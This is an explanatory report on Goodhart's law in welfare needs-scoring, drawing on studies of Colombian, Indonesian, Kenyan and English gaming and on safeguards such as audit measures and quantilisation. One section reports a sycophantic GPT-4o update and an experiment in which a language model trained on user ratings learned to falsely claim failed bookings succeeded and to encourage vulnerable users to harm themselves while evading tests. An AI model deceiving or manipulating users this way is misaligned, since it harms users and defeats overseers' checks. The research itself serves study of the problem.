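El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a program that recommends content, represented by a number, to a user who is happiest when that number is close to a fixed inner preference. The content the user has already seen shifts what they ask for next. The designers know the inner preference exactly but underestimate this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the designers' measure of satisfaction had a correlation of about 0.8 with the true goal. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099,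 scored only 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the version that did best on that goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against treating so simple a simulation as strong evidence about real systems, but it does show that a measure can correlate well with the true goal across all versions and still be badly wrong about the one a search will select.

### Assistants trained on approval

OpenAI met this problem with real users when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

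OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such a model by scoring its responses with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that the relative weights of the signals shape the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check. The equivalent in a wellbeing index is adding one dimension and so reducing the influence of another. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

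Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. Trial users' approval was a poor check on a model trained partly to win approval, since flattery would raise approval in both training and the trial. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would help with advice people come to regret, but not with a change in what they want.

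A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its makers had already trained to behave safely, to earn favourable ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. In each round of training, the researchers collected conversations, noted which ones the simulated users liked or disliked, and made the liked behaviour more likely.

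In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. A welfare agency that asks people to rate a call as soon as it ends would create a similar incentive, because a claimant can't yet know whether the promised referral exists. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft and approved when the assistant encouraged them to give in. The assistant learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

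Most people would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers then divided the users in that setting. Some had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or over-dependent on the assistant, and the others seemed independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, an inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users. The manipulative models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

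Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble, and they concede that simulated ratings don't represent real users as a whole. They argue only that some real people plausibly respond this way. Their experiments are good evidence that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it, but weak evidence about how often this would happen in a real service. A larger satisfaction survey would not have exposed the problem, because the users whom the model encouraged to harm themselves were giving it high ratings.

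## How claimants, assessors and governments respond when a score decides support

Claimants, assessors and officials have their own reasons to change a score that decides who gets support, which gives rise to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

Suppose the council helps everyone whose index is 36 or lower. With the first set of dimension weights, Joan's index is 40. Washing and dressing has a weight of 0.5, so one more point of need there would lower her index to 35 and get her the hours. One more point of need for company would lower it only to 38. Anyone who knows the weights can work out that the answer to change is the one about washing and dressing.

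Joan could tell the assessor that she can't manage her buttons when she can. Her score would be wrong, but her life would be the same. She could also change her life to fit the formula. If the council gave extra points to people who live alone, a claimant might ask a helpful lodger to leave, which would make the score misleading and the claimant worse off. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so awards marks for asking them. Students may then ask questions that get in the way of learning.

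Sometimes, though, a formula rewards a change worth making. If the council gave priority to people who attended a balance class, Joan might go only for the priority and still end up steadier on the stairs. An agency that treats every response to its formula as cheating would discourage such changes too.

Claimants and agencies may also want to move the same number in opposite directions. Joan gets help if her index is low, while a care provider looks successful if her index rises. If she overstates her trouble with washing this year and scores 35, then answers honestly next year and scores 40, the provider can report a five-point gain although nothing has improved. Neither Joan nor the provider has a reason to correct the first answer.

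### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, the Colombian government began using a poverty score called SISBEN to decide who could receive social programmes. Municipal staff went door to door with a questionnaire about housing, utilities, education and family circumstances. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. An urban family with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality chose when to hold the interviews and processed the answers itself.

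*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, collected between 1994 and 2003. In the early years many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose around mayoral elections. This let mayors take credit for the interviews at election time, though it was not necessarily corrupt, since the families may well have needed them.

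Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the exact formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 the distribution of scores had a sharp break at 47, with many more families just below the line than just above it, and the break grew over the following years. The same score, calculated from national household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003 that were not used to decide benefits, had a smooth distribution. Camacho and Conover also found no sign that municipalities had shifted their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods, which might have explained the break without manipulation.

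When the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most of them matched, so in most places someone had entered answers that produced a lower total rather than changing the total itself. In one municipality, about 45,000 people were interviewed on the same day and all scored 31. Their recorded schooling, earnings and possessions were identical, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk had handled them all. Because these people came from different neighbourhoods, copying between neighbours is very unlikely to explain the match.

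To look for similar cases elsewhere, Camacho and Conover searched for municipalities and months in which an unusually large share of families had almost the same answers as another family. They found about 415,000 people with suspicious records. Of these, 97 per cent scored below the threshold, compared with half of people in the 1993 survey. Ninety-one per cent were interviewed after 1997.

That is a little over 2 per cent of the 18 million records, but a poor estimate of the total, because the search would miss an official who changed one answer per family and could include some honest families who happened to be alike. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites Camacho and Conover's published article for an estimate that the manipulation amounted to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

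Camacho and Conover explain the change with a model of a mayor who can win votes by holding interviews before an election or by lowering scores. The formula made it easier to lower scores, because officials could now find a set of answers that fell below the line and reuse it. The model predicts more cheating where an extra vote is worth more, and the break at 47 was indeed larger in municipalities with closer elections. It was smaller in municipalities with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation, though the evidence for this is weaker.

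The timing suggests that releasing the formula led to the distortion, but Colombia had no comparison group of municipalities that didn't receive it. During the same years, the public was learning that a low score mattered more than an interview, so demand for low scores may have grown as officials learned how to supply them. The records do establish that much of the distortion happened on too large a scale for individual families to have produced it.

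Households can also distort a score. In Georgia, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found many households clustered at a threshold in the national welfare score, and they treat this clustering as manipulation by the households.

### Televisions in Indonesia

Officials in Indonesia also visit households and predict who is poor from their possessions. People there tell stories of families who hide a television or a motorcycle under a tarpaulin when the interviewer arrives. A bigger worry is that families might not buy useful things at all for fear of losing benefits. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) cite an old precedent in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*: when England and Scotland taxed windows as a visible sign of wealth, people boarded them up.

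The researchers tested this by changing the Indonesian government's own questionnaire, which interviewers took to 25 million households in 2015. In a random half of the provinces, interviewers asked whether the household had a flat-screen television, and in the other half they asked how many rooms the house had. A second random division determined whether they asked about mobile phone SIM cards or a modern toilet. The government rarely drops questions from one round to the next, so families could reasonably expect to be asked the new ones again.

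About six months later, a separate national survey asked all respondents about all four items but played no part in deciding benefits. Even so, households in provinces where the first questionnaire had mentioned televisions were 15 per cent less likely to report having one. A year after that, the difference had disappeared. The researchers found no such effect for rooms, toilets or SIM cards.

Shops' sales figures showed that families had not stopped buying televisions. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that at least 96 per cent of the fall in reported ownership came from people changing what they told the interviewer. Phone companies' records showed no fall in active SIM cards either, though that estimate is less precise. The new questions led some people to give false answers for a while, but there was little sign that anyone changed what they owned.

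This is reassuring about what people buy, but less so about what they tell surveys. People hid televisions from an interviewer who had no influence on their benefits, perhaps because they didn't know that or didn't believe it. A council that checks its index with a separate questionnaire can't assume people will answer frankly just because their answers don't affect their support.

### Why the two countries differ

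The Indonesian and Colombian findings are compatible, partly because they concern different people. A Colombian official could lower thousands of scores from a desk and might gain votes for his party. An Indonesian family could change only its own score, and doing so honestly would mean going without a television for a benefit it might not get.

Colombian officials also knew the whole formula and the threshold, whereas Indonesian families knew only the questions, including 34 on housing and possessions. The government kept the formula secret, so a family couldn't tell whether owning a television would affect its score. The answers to the added questions never entered the formula. If families had understood and responded to the whole system, it would have been like a tax of about 15 per cent on their consumption, which is large enough to change behaviour.

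The studies also measured different things. In Colombia, Camacho and Conover looked at the scores that decided benefits. In Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues looked at sales and at answers to a separate survey, neither of which would reveal an official altering the benefit records. The Indonesian results therefore don't show that such scores are safe, and the Colombian results don't show that poor families usually lie.

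In both countries people mostly chose the easiest response available, which was a false entry for officials and a false answer for families. A council can apply this to Joan's questionnaire by asking how hard each answer would be to change, who would bear that burden, and how much the change would move the index.

### A score designed with gaming in mind

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured how hard it is for people to manipulate the behaviour a score depends on, and built that difficulty into a scoring rule. Their paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, describes a field experiment in Kenya with a phone app that resembled the apps lenders use to judge borrowers. It recorded how people used their phones, such as how many calls and texts they made, but not what they said. Each week, participants could earn money that depended on this behaviour. The 2020 version of the paper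 reports 1,557 participants, recruited around Nairobi.

In some weeks people received no reward for changing anything, so the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app offered each person a randomly chosen reward for one kind of action, for example 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening. The researchers then estimated how difficult each behaviour was to change, using a simple model. Someone who would normally take an action x₀ times a week chooses a new number x to maximise

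reward × x − ½ × c × (x − x₀)²

where c measures how quickly the effort grows. The best choice is to take the action reward/c more times than usual. The table uses values of c from the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), and shows what the model predicts for a reward of one US cent per action.

| Behaviour | c | Extra per week for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
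| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Number of people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts are cheap and a person can send them alone, but hearing from more people requires their cooperation. Complicated patterns, such as variation in the length of someone's calls, were harder to change than simple averages.

The researchers then compared two kinds of scoring rule. An ordinary rule uses the weights that best predict a trait such as income from people's normal behaviour. The alternative uses the weights that will predict best after people have responded to them. People who sent more texts tended to be poorer, so the ordinary rule for income deducted about 0.4 cents per text. The alternative deducted only about 0.1 cents and put some weight on evening texts instead. In the model, the ordinary rule would lead someone to send 11 fewer texts and gain 4.5 cents, while the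 smaller penalty would lead them to send three fewer and gain 0.3 cents. The gain from gaming grows with the square of the weight, so reducing a weight to about a quarter removes over nine tenths of the gain.

In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted from their phone use that they had a high income or some other characteristic. The rule they faced and whether they could see it were chosen at random. Those who saw the rule also got a calculator that showed the payment for any behaviour they entered.

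Björkegren and colleagues report that making the ordinary rule public worsened its performance by 23 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for the alternative. Among people who could see the rules, the alternative's typical error was $4.31, about 13 per cent smaller than the ordinary rule's $4.93. When the rules were hidden, the difference was only 20 cents. People who had to guess what a rich person's phone use looked like often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

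These gains are useful, but they came from a small comparison of a few hundred weekly results, and the predictions were already poor. Phone behaviour explained only about 2 per cent of the differences in income. The typical error was larger than the average payment of roughly $3, so a rule that resists gaming can still be a bad measure. The experiment also dealt with behaviours that don't cause the outcome, since sending fewer texts doesn't raise anyone's income. An agency that used this method on Joan's balance class might reduce the reward for something that helps her.

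Few welfare agencies could run such an experiment before setting a formula, so the researchers tried asking people in a survey how much they would change their behaviour for a given reward. The answers greatly exaggerated how hard it was to send extra texts. Even so, the researchers' model predicted that a rule for income based on these answers would achieve about four fifths of the improvement possible using the experiment's measurements. For intelligence, the other characteristic they checked, almost no improvement was possible.

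People's ability to game the rules also differed. Participants at the 90th percentile of this ability could change their behaviour two and a half times as easily as those at the 10th. When some people can shift their scores further than others, the score partly measures skill at gaming, and the agency can't correct it by subtracting the same amount from everyone. In a welfare office, one claimant might have an advantage because her daughter has read the guidance, while Joan has no one to read it for her.

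Björkegren and colleagues point out that gaming can improve a prediction if the people the policymaker wants to reach find it easiest. Someone with little money may be more willing to spend a morning queuing for a food parcel than someone who doesn't need it. For care at home the opposite is probably true, because the people in greatest need are often the least able to fill in a long form.

### Targets for hospitals and ambulances

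When an agency is itself judged by a number, its staff have the same choice between improving the service and improving the record. Between 2001 and 2005, the government rated English hospital and ambulance trusts each year from zero to three stars, largely on whether they met a few central targets. Poor ratings were published, and chief executives could lose their jobs over them. *What's Measured is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) examines what happened.

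Ambulance crews were supposed to reach three quarters of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Reported performance improved greatly, but some services recorded many response times just below eight minutes and far fewer just above, much like the pattern in Colombian scores around 47. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times. Services also differed widely in the share of calls they classed as life-threatening. Emergency departments had a target maximum stay of four hours, and some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside because the clock didn't start until they came inside.

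But much of the effort went into improving the service, and fewer patients waited very long for hospital treatment. Bevan and Hood didn't dismiss the targets, but they objected that the government had no systematic way to check the figures, so nobody could say how much of the reported improvement was real or how far care had worsened where there was no target.

Bevan and Hood distinguish several kinds of gaming that could easily appear in a care service. Suppose the council pays a provider for every client whose index rises by at least five points. The provider will do best by concentrating on clients who are likely to gain four, and may neglect those who would gain one or have already gained six, which is a threshold effect. If the council raises the target every time the provider beats it, the provider has a reason to hold back this year to avoid a harder target next year. Economists call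 this a ratchet effect. If the index leaves out pain, staff may do less about it. Bevan and Hood call this output distortion, and it can happen even when all the recorded data are accurate.

People who work with a measure every day may also start to treat it as the goal. Manheim describes research on managers who do this with imperfect measures. Such a manager might let Joan's care get worse with a clear conscience because every figure on the monthly report is improving. Checking for false records would not reveal the problem.

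### Wellbeing as a government's target

Some economists want governments to aim directly for higher wellbeing, usually as people report it in surveys. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007), Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer argue that governments should not try to maximise it, partly because of the incentives this would create. Once happiness is an official goal, a government that wants re-election has reason to make the figures look good, and citizens have reason to answer surveys in ways that favour their interests.

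A government could raise its score without inventing any answers, by choosing a question that draws higher ratings or by leaving people in prisons and care homes out of the sample. If care home residents make up 2 per cent of a population and average 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, while everyone else averages 7, leaving them out raises the national figure from 6.94 to 7. National averages usually move so slowly that a minister could present this small rise as a year's progress.

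Frey and Stutzer also object to the political effects of maximising happiness. They argue that a government that uses happiness scores to work out the best policy treats citizens as measuring stations, which report their feelings and have no further role, although people also care about having a say in decisions. They think happiness research should inform public debate, and the state should concentrate on institutions through which people can pursue their own ideas of a good life.

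A government could make a wellbeing measure less reliable without trying to manipulate it. Benjamin, Heffetz and Kimball, with Kristen Cooper, argued this in a passage they cut from a published reply to advocates of wellbeing policy, which Kimball later printed in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*. They suppose that people's satisfaction answers give too little weight to the future, to people in other countries or to what money buys. A government maximising satisfaction on a limited budget would then shift money towards spending that raises the answers, so education, foreign aid and income support could lose funding. Satisfaction would become a worse guide to what people want because the government had acted on it. They say that to rule this out, one would have to be sure the measure could never rise while overall wellbeing fell.

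This is the problem of omitted dimensions again, on a national scale and without any cheating. The group still wants governments to collect wellbeing survey data routinely, but thinks the measures aren't yet ready to compete with traditional economic indicators.

Frey and Stutzer were replying to *A happy choice* (2020), in which Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark, Christian Krekel and Richard Layard defend wellbeing as the goal of government. They favour measures based on people's own evaluations of their lives, partly out of respect for citizens as political agents. This reasonably answers the charge that experts would impose their idea of a good life. It answers Frey and Stutzer's point about politics less well, because someone who rates her life at 6 has not said what she wants the government to do about it.

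Advocates can also reply that governments already pursue numbers such as growth and unemployment, and that nobody has proposed abolishing economic statistics even though governments have manipulated some of them. An independent statistical office could choose the questions and the sample. In a survey of 100,000 people, a respondent who answers 4 instead of 7 lowers the average by only 0.00003, so lying achieves practically nothing, whereas Joan's answer decides whether she gets six hours of help.

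That last reply is arithmetically sound, but the Indonesian experiment weakens it. Households there concealed televisions in a survey even though their answers could not affect them. People who believe that a sad answer will bring money to their town may give one even if they are wrong, and if an organisation encourages thousands of them to do so, the average will move. An independent statistical office can protect the figures from ministers better than from respondents. It cannot fix the problem that Benjamin and his co-authors describe, because in that case the answers are honest and the figures are correct. On balance, the advocates make a good case for using wellbeing data alongside other evidence but a weaker one for maximising a single satisfaction score.

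### When a false answer corrects the score

An index that omits something important, as the council's omits pain, is wrong even when every applicant answers truthfully, and an applicant may know this better than anyone. Suppose Joan's pain scores 8 out of 10, and a better index gives pain a weight of 0.2 and reduces the other weights in proportion. Her average need would rise from 6.0 to 6.4, and her index would fall from 40 to 36, low enough for help.

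The assessor asks Joan how well she can wash and dress. An honest answer would score 6, but Joan thinks about how much it hurts, says she can hardly manage, and gets a 7. That brings her index to 35, one point from the figure the better index would have given her. An honest answer would have left it four points away. If she has a claim of need to those hours, as she would on most of the accounts of need described earlier, it is hard to say she has taken something that wasn't hers.

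But the council can't tell her from someone who exaggerates without such a reason. Camacho and Conover stress that cheating takes resources from the people a programme is meant for. When the number of hours is fixed, every successful false answer may displace somebody, such as a neighbour with the same pain and scores who answered truthfully because he thought he had to. A system that relies on applicants to correct its omissions helps those who are confident enough, or well enough advised, to do so.

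Joan's answer also misinforms the council, which will record that she needs more help with washing and so may send a carer when a nurse would do her more good. If hundreds of people in pain do the same, the council will see growing demand for help with washing and no sign that the questionnaire omits pain. The next revision may then give washing even more weight.

An assessor who raises the score on Joan's behalf creates the same false record, with less excuse, because the assessor can tell the council what the form leaves out and Joan cannot. None of the questions on the form is about the thing that keeps her awake, and the assessor has another visit at eleven. If the council wants the truth from her, it has to give her a place to say it and some reason to think it will count.

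## Limiting and detecting the distortion

The council could start by asking Joan about pain, which its questionnaire omits. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of a goal that was left out can be valuable, because it reduces the pressure to sacrifice that goal.

Every new item lengthens the visit, though, and gives claimants and assessors another answer to adjust. It also gives little protection if people can distort it in the same way as the old ones. Pain is also harder for an assessor to observe than Joan climbing the stairs. Manheim therefore recommends trying to game a measure before adopting it. The council could ask experienced care staff and a claimants' adviser to get an invented client's index down to 36 with as little effort as possible, and then change the questions they exploited. Manheim warns that people often do such exercises badly, and that rules written to block every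 trick can remove the discretion that good staff need.

### Floors and diminishing returns

A system can trade away a dimension even if it measures it, unless that dimension has a floor, a minimum that the system must respect whatever it could gain elsewhere. In the earlier model with 100 hours to divide, maximising practical care alone led to a loss of 29 per cent. Reserving 20 hours for company would have cut that loss to 5 per cent. The council could set that floor without knowing the correct weights.

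The floor has to apply to each person. A rule that ten clients must average two visits a week allows the system to give five of them four visits each and the others none. The floor also has to be something the council can deliver. It can promise Arthur a weekly visitor, but no amount of help will keep his mobility above a fixed level as his Parkinson's disease advances. Each floor also uses up resources. If the floors take 95 of the 100 hours, only five are left to allocate using the index.

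A minimum can also become the normal level of service. Manheim cites the safety specialist Steven Shorrock, who observed this with a limit on airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to measure the hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible. Likewise, a provider that used to send Joan two visitors a week might send only one if the rules require no more.

Diminishing returns are a gentler safeguard. Suppose the council scores each dimension of someone's wellbeing from 0 to 10 and adds up the square roots of the scores. Going from 8 to 9 then adds 0.17 to the total, while going from 1 to 2 adds 0.41. A system that maximises this total will usually focus on whichever dimension is going worst, and each further point lost on a neglected dimension will lower the total by more than the last. Neither safeguard protects anything the index doesn't measure. The choice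 of curve also sets exchange rates between the dimensions, as it did in the Human Development Index, so the council should calculate those rates before adopting a curve.

### Checking the scores against what happens later

An index can include sensible dimensions and still identify the wrong people. To test for this, the council could score several hundred applicants while still using the old system to make decisions, then check a year later whether those with low scores had more falls, hospital admissions and moves into care homes. These outcomes are proxies too, but they don't depend on how Joan felt on the morning of the assessment. The main drawback is that the council would have to wait a year before using the index.

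Checking whether the index predicts outcomes becomes harder once a council uses it to decide who gets help. Suppose people who score 30 would have a 40 per cent chance of a hospital admission without help, and people who score 45 would have a 20 per cent chance. If the council helps the first group and halves their risk, the records will show 20 per cent in both groups. The index then seems useless, even though it correctly identified the people at higher risk. To avoid this mistake, the council has to compare people with the same score who did and did not get help.

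### Choosing among good options

Even a well-tested index contains errors, and a system that always takes the highest-scoring option will tend to choose options that the index overrates. An agency can reduce this problem by setting a score to reach instead of seeking the highest one. Manheim suggests that salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a target have less reason to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers than those who compete to sell the most. The drawback is complacency, since nobody gains by exceeding the target.

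Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed a more precise method called quantilisation, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The system starts with options that people already use, ranks them by the measure, and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

Suppose care staff have used 1,000 care plans. Of these, 995 raise wellbeing by amounts spread evenly from 0 to 10 points, and the index ranks them correctly. The other five each lower wellbeing by 20 points, but a flaw in the index gives them the highest scores.

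| The system picks from | Chance of a flawed plan | Average true effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans | 0.5% | 4.9 |
| The top half | 1% | 7.2 |
| The top tenth | 5% | 8.0 |
| The top hundredth | 50% | −5.0 |
| The single highest score | 100% | −20 |

A quantiliser limits harm because it can't choose any plan more than 1/q times as often as a random choice from the original plans would. Random choice here causes an average of 0.1 points of harm, so choosing from the top tenth (q = 0.1) causes at most 1 point on average. The council can rely on this limit without knowing which plans are flawed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, though it adds that the approach is far from satisfactory.

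The fraction to choose from is hard to set. If 50 of the plans were flawed instead of five, choosing from the top tenth would lower wellbeing by 5 points on average. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that a quantilising system's average loss gets close to zero when only a small fraction of the options have false scores, but an agency seldom knows how many do. In a table of safeguards for AI systems, *MONA* (2025) notes that it is hard to assess what counts as good enough. Repeated draws also increase the number of people harmed. Even with only five flawed plans, if the council drew a separate plan from the top tenth for each of 200 clients, about ten of them would get a harmful one.

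*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on whether there is a limit to how much good the measure can miss. Without a limit, large hidden benefits in some of the usual plans could offset large hidden harms in others, so that the plans looked safe on average. The top tenth might then contain all of the harms and none of the benefits.

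Carey also tested the method on three computer tasks, two simulations of movement and a pinball game. In each, a system that maximised the proxy scored well on it and did badly at the real task. One was rewarded for leaning forward and fell over instead of walking. Quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks, but a quantiliser clearly beat a system that imitated the human players only in the walking task. In the other two, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. If the same were true of care plans, the council would do as well by copying its experienced staff.

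A council that wants less risk could instead tell the system to stay close to current practice. *MONA* also lists this option, but objects that how far a system moves from a safe starting point doesn't necessarily reflect the danger. For example, moving every visit by ten minutes changes thousands of records and harms hardly anyone, while cancelling one woman's insulin reminder could kill her, even though it changes a single record.

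### Secret, random and varied measures

Limits on the system's search don't stop people from gaming the score. Manheim suggests several ways to make gaming harder. The simplest is to keep the formula secret so that claimants can't aim at it. But this protection weakens as people compare results and infer what counts, so he thinks secret measures work best when an organisation uses them once and then replaces them, as schools do with exam questions.

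Secrecy also conflicts with a claimant's right to an explanation. Manheim notes that transparency may be a legal requirement, and that public authorities face a higher burden of fairness than private firms. If the council refuses Joan and tells her only that her needs were too low, she can't tell whether the assessor made a mistake. A useful letter would give her need scores, which were 6 for washing and dressing, 4 for moving about and 9 for company. It would also explain that her index, which is 100 minus ten times their weighted average, is 40, and that the council helps only people at 36 or below. But an adviser who saw that letter and a similar one to Arthur could work out all three dimension weights with school algebra. The council can't give everyone adequate reasons and keep a formula this simple secret for long.

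The council should therefore publish the formula and keep secret only what Joan doesn't need to challenge her result, such as which homes will get an unannounced second assessment. Publishing it gives up some protection, but hiding the formula from the public would not have prevented the mass falsification in Colombia, where the central government had explained the formula to municipal officials. Rules that are harder to manipulate, like those in the Kenyan experiment, at least don't depend on secrecy.

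Randomisation discourages gaming by making its reward uncertain. If the weight on washing might be 0.5 or 0.2, Joan can't tell whether one false point will lower her index by 5 or by 2. But Joan and Arthur swap places under the two sets of weights in the first example, so if the weights were drawn at random, chance would decide which of them is ranked as worse off. Manheim acknowledges that people see randomised measures as less fair. Randomly choosing which assessments to check seems better, because the only disadvantage to honest claimants is a second visit.

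Choosing the weights after all the answers are in would also make them hard to target, but officials could then pick weights that favoured people they liked. Manheim suggests that an outside party make such choices, or that the agency commit in advance to a random draw at the end.

Diversification means using several measures that are hard to distort in the same way. The council could combine the interview with what the assessor observes, what a relative reports and what the pharmacy has dispensed. Joan would find it harder to change all four than one. But each source adds its own errors, and someone without relatives or a regular doctor would have less evidence to support her claim. Manheim argues for all these methods from examples and doesn't test how much gaming each one prevents, so the council would have to find that out itself.

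### An audit measure

No set of precautions is complete, so the council also needs a way to notice when they fail. An audit measure is a separate measure of wellbeing used only to check the index. It should use different questions and interviewers, and cover things the index omits.

In an invented case, the average index among the council's clients rises from 50 to 56 over one year. An outside body interviews a random sample of 400 clients each year, and its audit measure rises from 60 to 60.6. Percentage changes on the two scales aren't directly comparable, because neither scale has a natural zero. But before the council began to maximise the index, clients whose index rose by 6 points typically gained 3 on the audit measure, so the council should have seen a rise of about 3 points rather than 0.6.

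The gap could still be chance. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and the body interviews a fresh sample each year, the 95 per cent margin of error on the change is about 2.8 points, so the true rise could be 3. If it interviews the same 400 people both years and their answers have a correlation of 0.7 between years, the margin shrinks to 1.5 points. That would make a rise of 3 points unlikely, although the second round would miss people who had died or moved away. The council would then have several explanations to test.

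| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The benefits take time to appear | See whether the audit measure has risen among people who got help earliest |
| The council now serves healthier people | Compare only people who were clients in both years |
| Clients joined after a bad spell and recovered anyway | Compare them with similar applicants who got no help |
| Assessors have become more generous | Ask outside assessors to rescore a random sample without seeing the first scores |
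| The system is cutting something the index omits | Look separately at each part of the audit measure, such as pain |
| The audit measure misses real improvements | See whether it rises after a successful hip operation |

More than one explanation may be true. Suppose the outside assessors find that the index should have risen by only 2 points. At the old rate, that would mean a gain of about 1 point on the audit measure, which is close to the 0.6 observed. Generous scoring would then account for most of the gap, and the council should retrain its assessors before it changes the formula. It should also decide in advance how large a gap would lead it to suspend the system, because managers who have just reported a 12 per cent improvement will be tempted to accept the explanation that suits them best.

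The audit measure also has weaknesses. Some people will answer guardedly, as the Indonesian families did when an unconnected survey asked about televisions. The interviews also cost money that could pay for care. And if managers' pay depended on the audit measure, it would become another target. Manheim describes how this happened to a British phonics test, which began as a way to identify children at risk of reading difficulties but was quickly used to grade teachers and schools.

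### Learning what works while helping those in need

One test in the table requires a comparison group of similar applicants who got no help. A council that always helps the people with the greatest need has no such group. It could run a randomised trial, which gives everyone the same chance of help, but it would then turn away many people in serious need.

Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, developed a compromise. Each person gets a chance of receiving help that rises with their need but never reaches 0 or 100 per cent. Because the agency knows those chances, it can correct for them afterwards and get an unbiased estimate of the programme's average effect. The method chooses the chances, p, that make this estimate as precise as possible. It does so by minimising the average of

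1/p + 1/(1 − p)

while staying within the budget and reaching a required level of need. At a chance of 50 per cent, this quantity is 4. At 90 per cent it is about 11, and at 99 per cent it is 101. Lowering a very needy person's chance from 99 to 90 per cent therefore makes her case far more informative, and she will still probably get help. The agency can add the method to whatever need score it already uses, and can calculate each person's chance when that person applies.

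Wilder and Welle tried the method on records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where Welle works for the human services department. One set covered 9,213 people who had been eligible for housing assistance, and for them the researchers measured need as the predicted risk of at least four emergency department visits in a year. The other covered 76,052 people released from jail, and there they used the predicted risk of returning within a year. They measured targeting by how many of the people heading for the bad outcome would be offered help.

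Their design achieved 90 per cent of the best possible targeting with about one and a half to three times as many people as an ordinary trial. The usual alternative is to help strictly by need and then compare people just above and just below the cut-off. That would have required four to ten times as many people as an ordinary trial, and it measures the effect only for people near the cut-off.

Nobody in the county gained or lost help because of this work. The researchers used real records of need but simulated the benefits. Their main analysis assumed that help reduced everyone's risk by a tenth, and the trade-off looked similar under other assumptions. In practice, some people would lose help to a less needy applicant because of a random draw, and the council would have to justify this to them. The justification is reasonable if the council doesn't know whether the programme works and will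 act on what it learns, but it is much weaker once good evidence exists.

The design estimates an average effect, which the council can use to decide whether to keep a programme but not to predict whether Joan would gain more than Arthur. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) examined that harder problem using five randomised trials, including one of cash grants to poor families in India and one of small school classes in Tennessee. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but individual benefits varied a great deal. When predictions were accurate, choosing people by their expected benefit worked much better than choosing them by risk, even for a policymaker who gave extra weight to the worst off. But the researchers had to simulate that accuracy by giving the model part of the outcomes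 in advance, because most of the trials had collected too little information to predict benefits that accurately.

### Whether to score individuals at all

If individual predictions are this difficult, the council might do better to choose neighbourhoods instead of individuals. Claimants would also have much less reason to exaggerate, since one false answer barely changes a neighbourhood's average.

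Imagine a council serving two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. A package of help costs £1,000, and assessing all 200 people costs £20,000. If the council assesses everyone, it pays the £20,000 first and then helps only people in need. If it doesn't, it starts with the needier neighbourhood and hands out packages there at random. The table shows how many people in need get a package.

| People in need in each neighbourhood | Budget | By neighbourhood | By individual assessment |
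|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | £80,000 | 64 | 60 |
| 50 and 50 | £80,000 | 40 | 60 |
| 80 and 20 | £160,000 | 92 | 100 |

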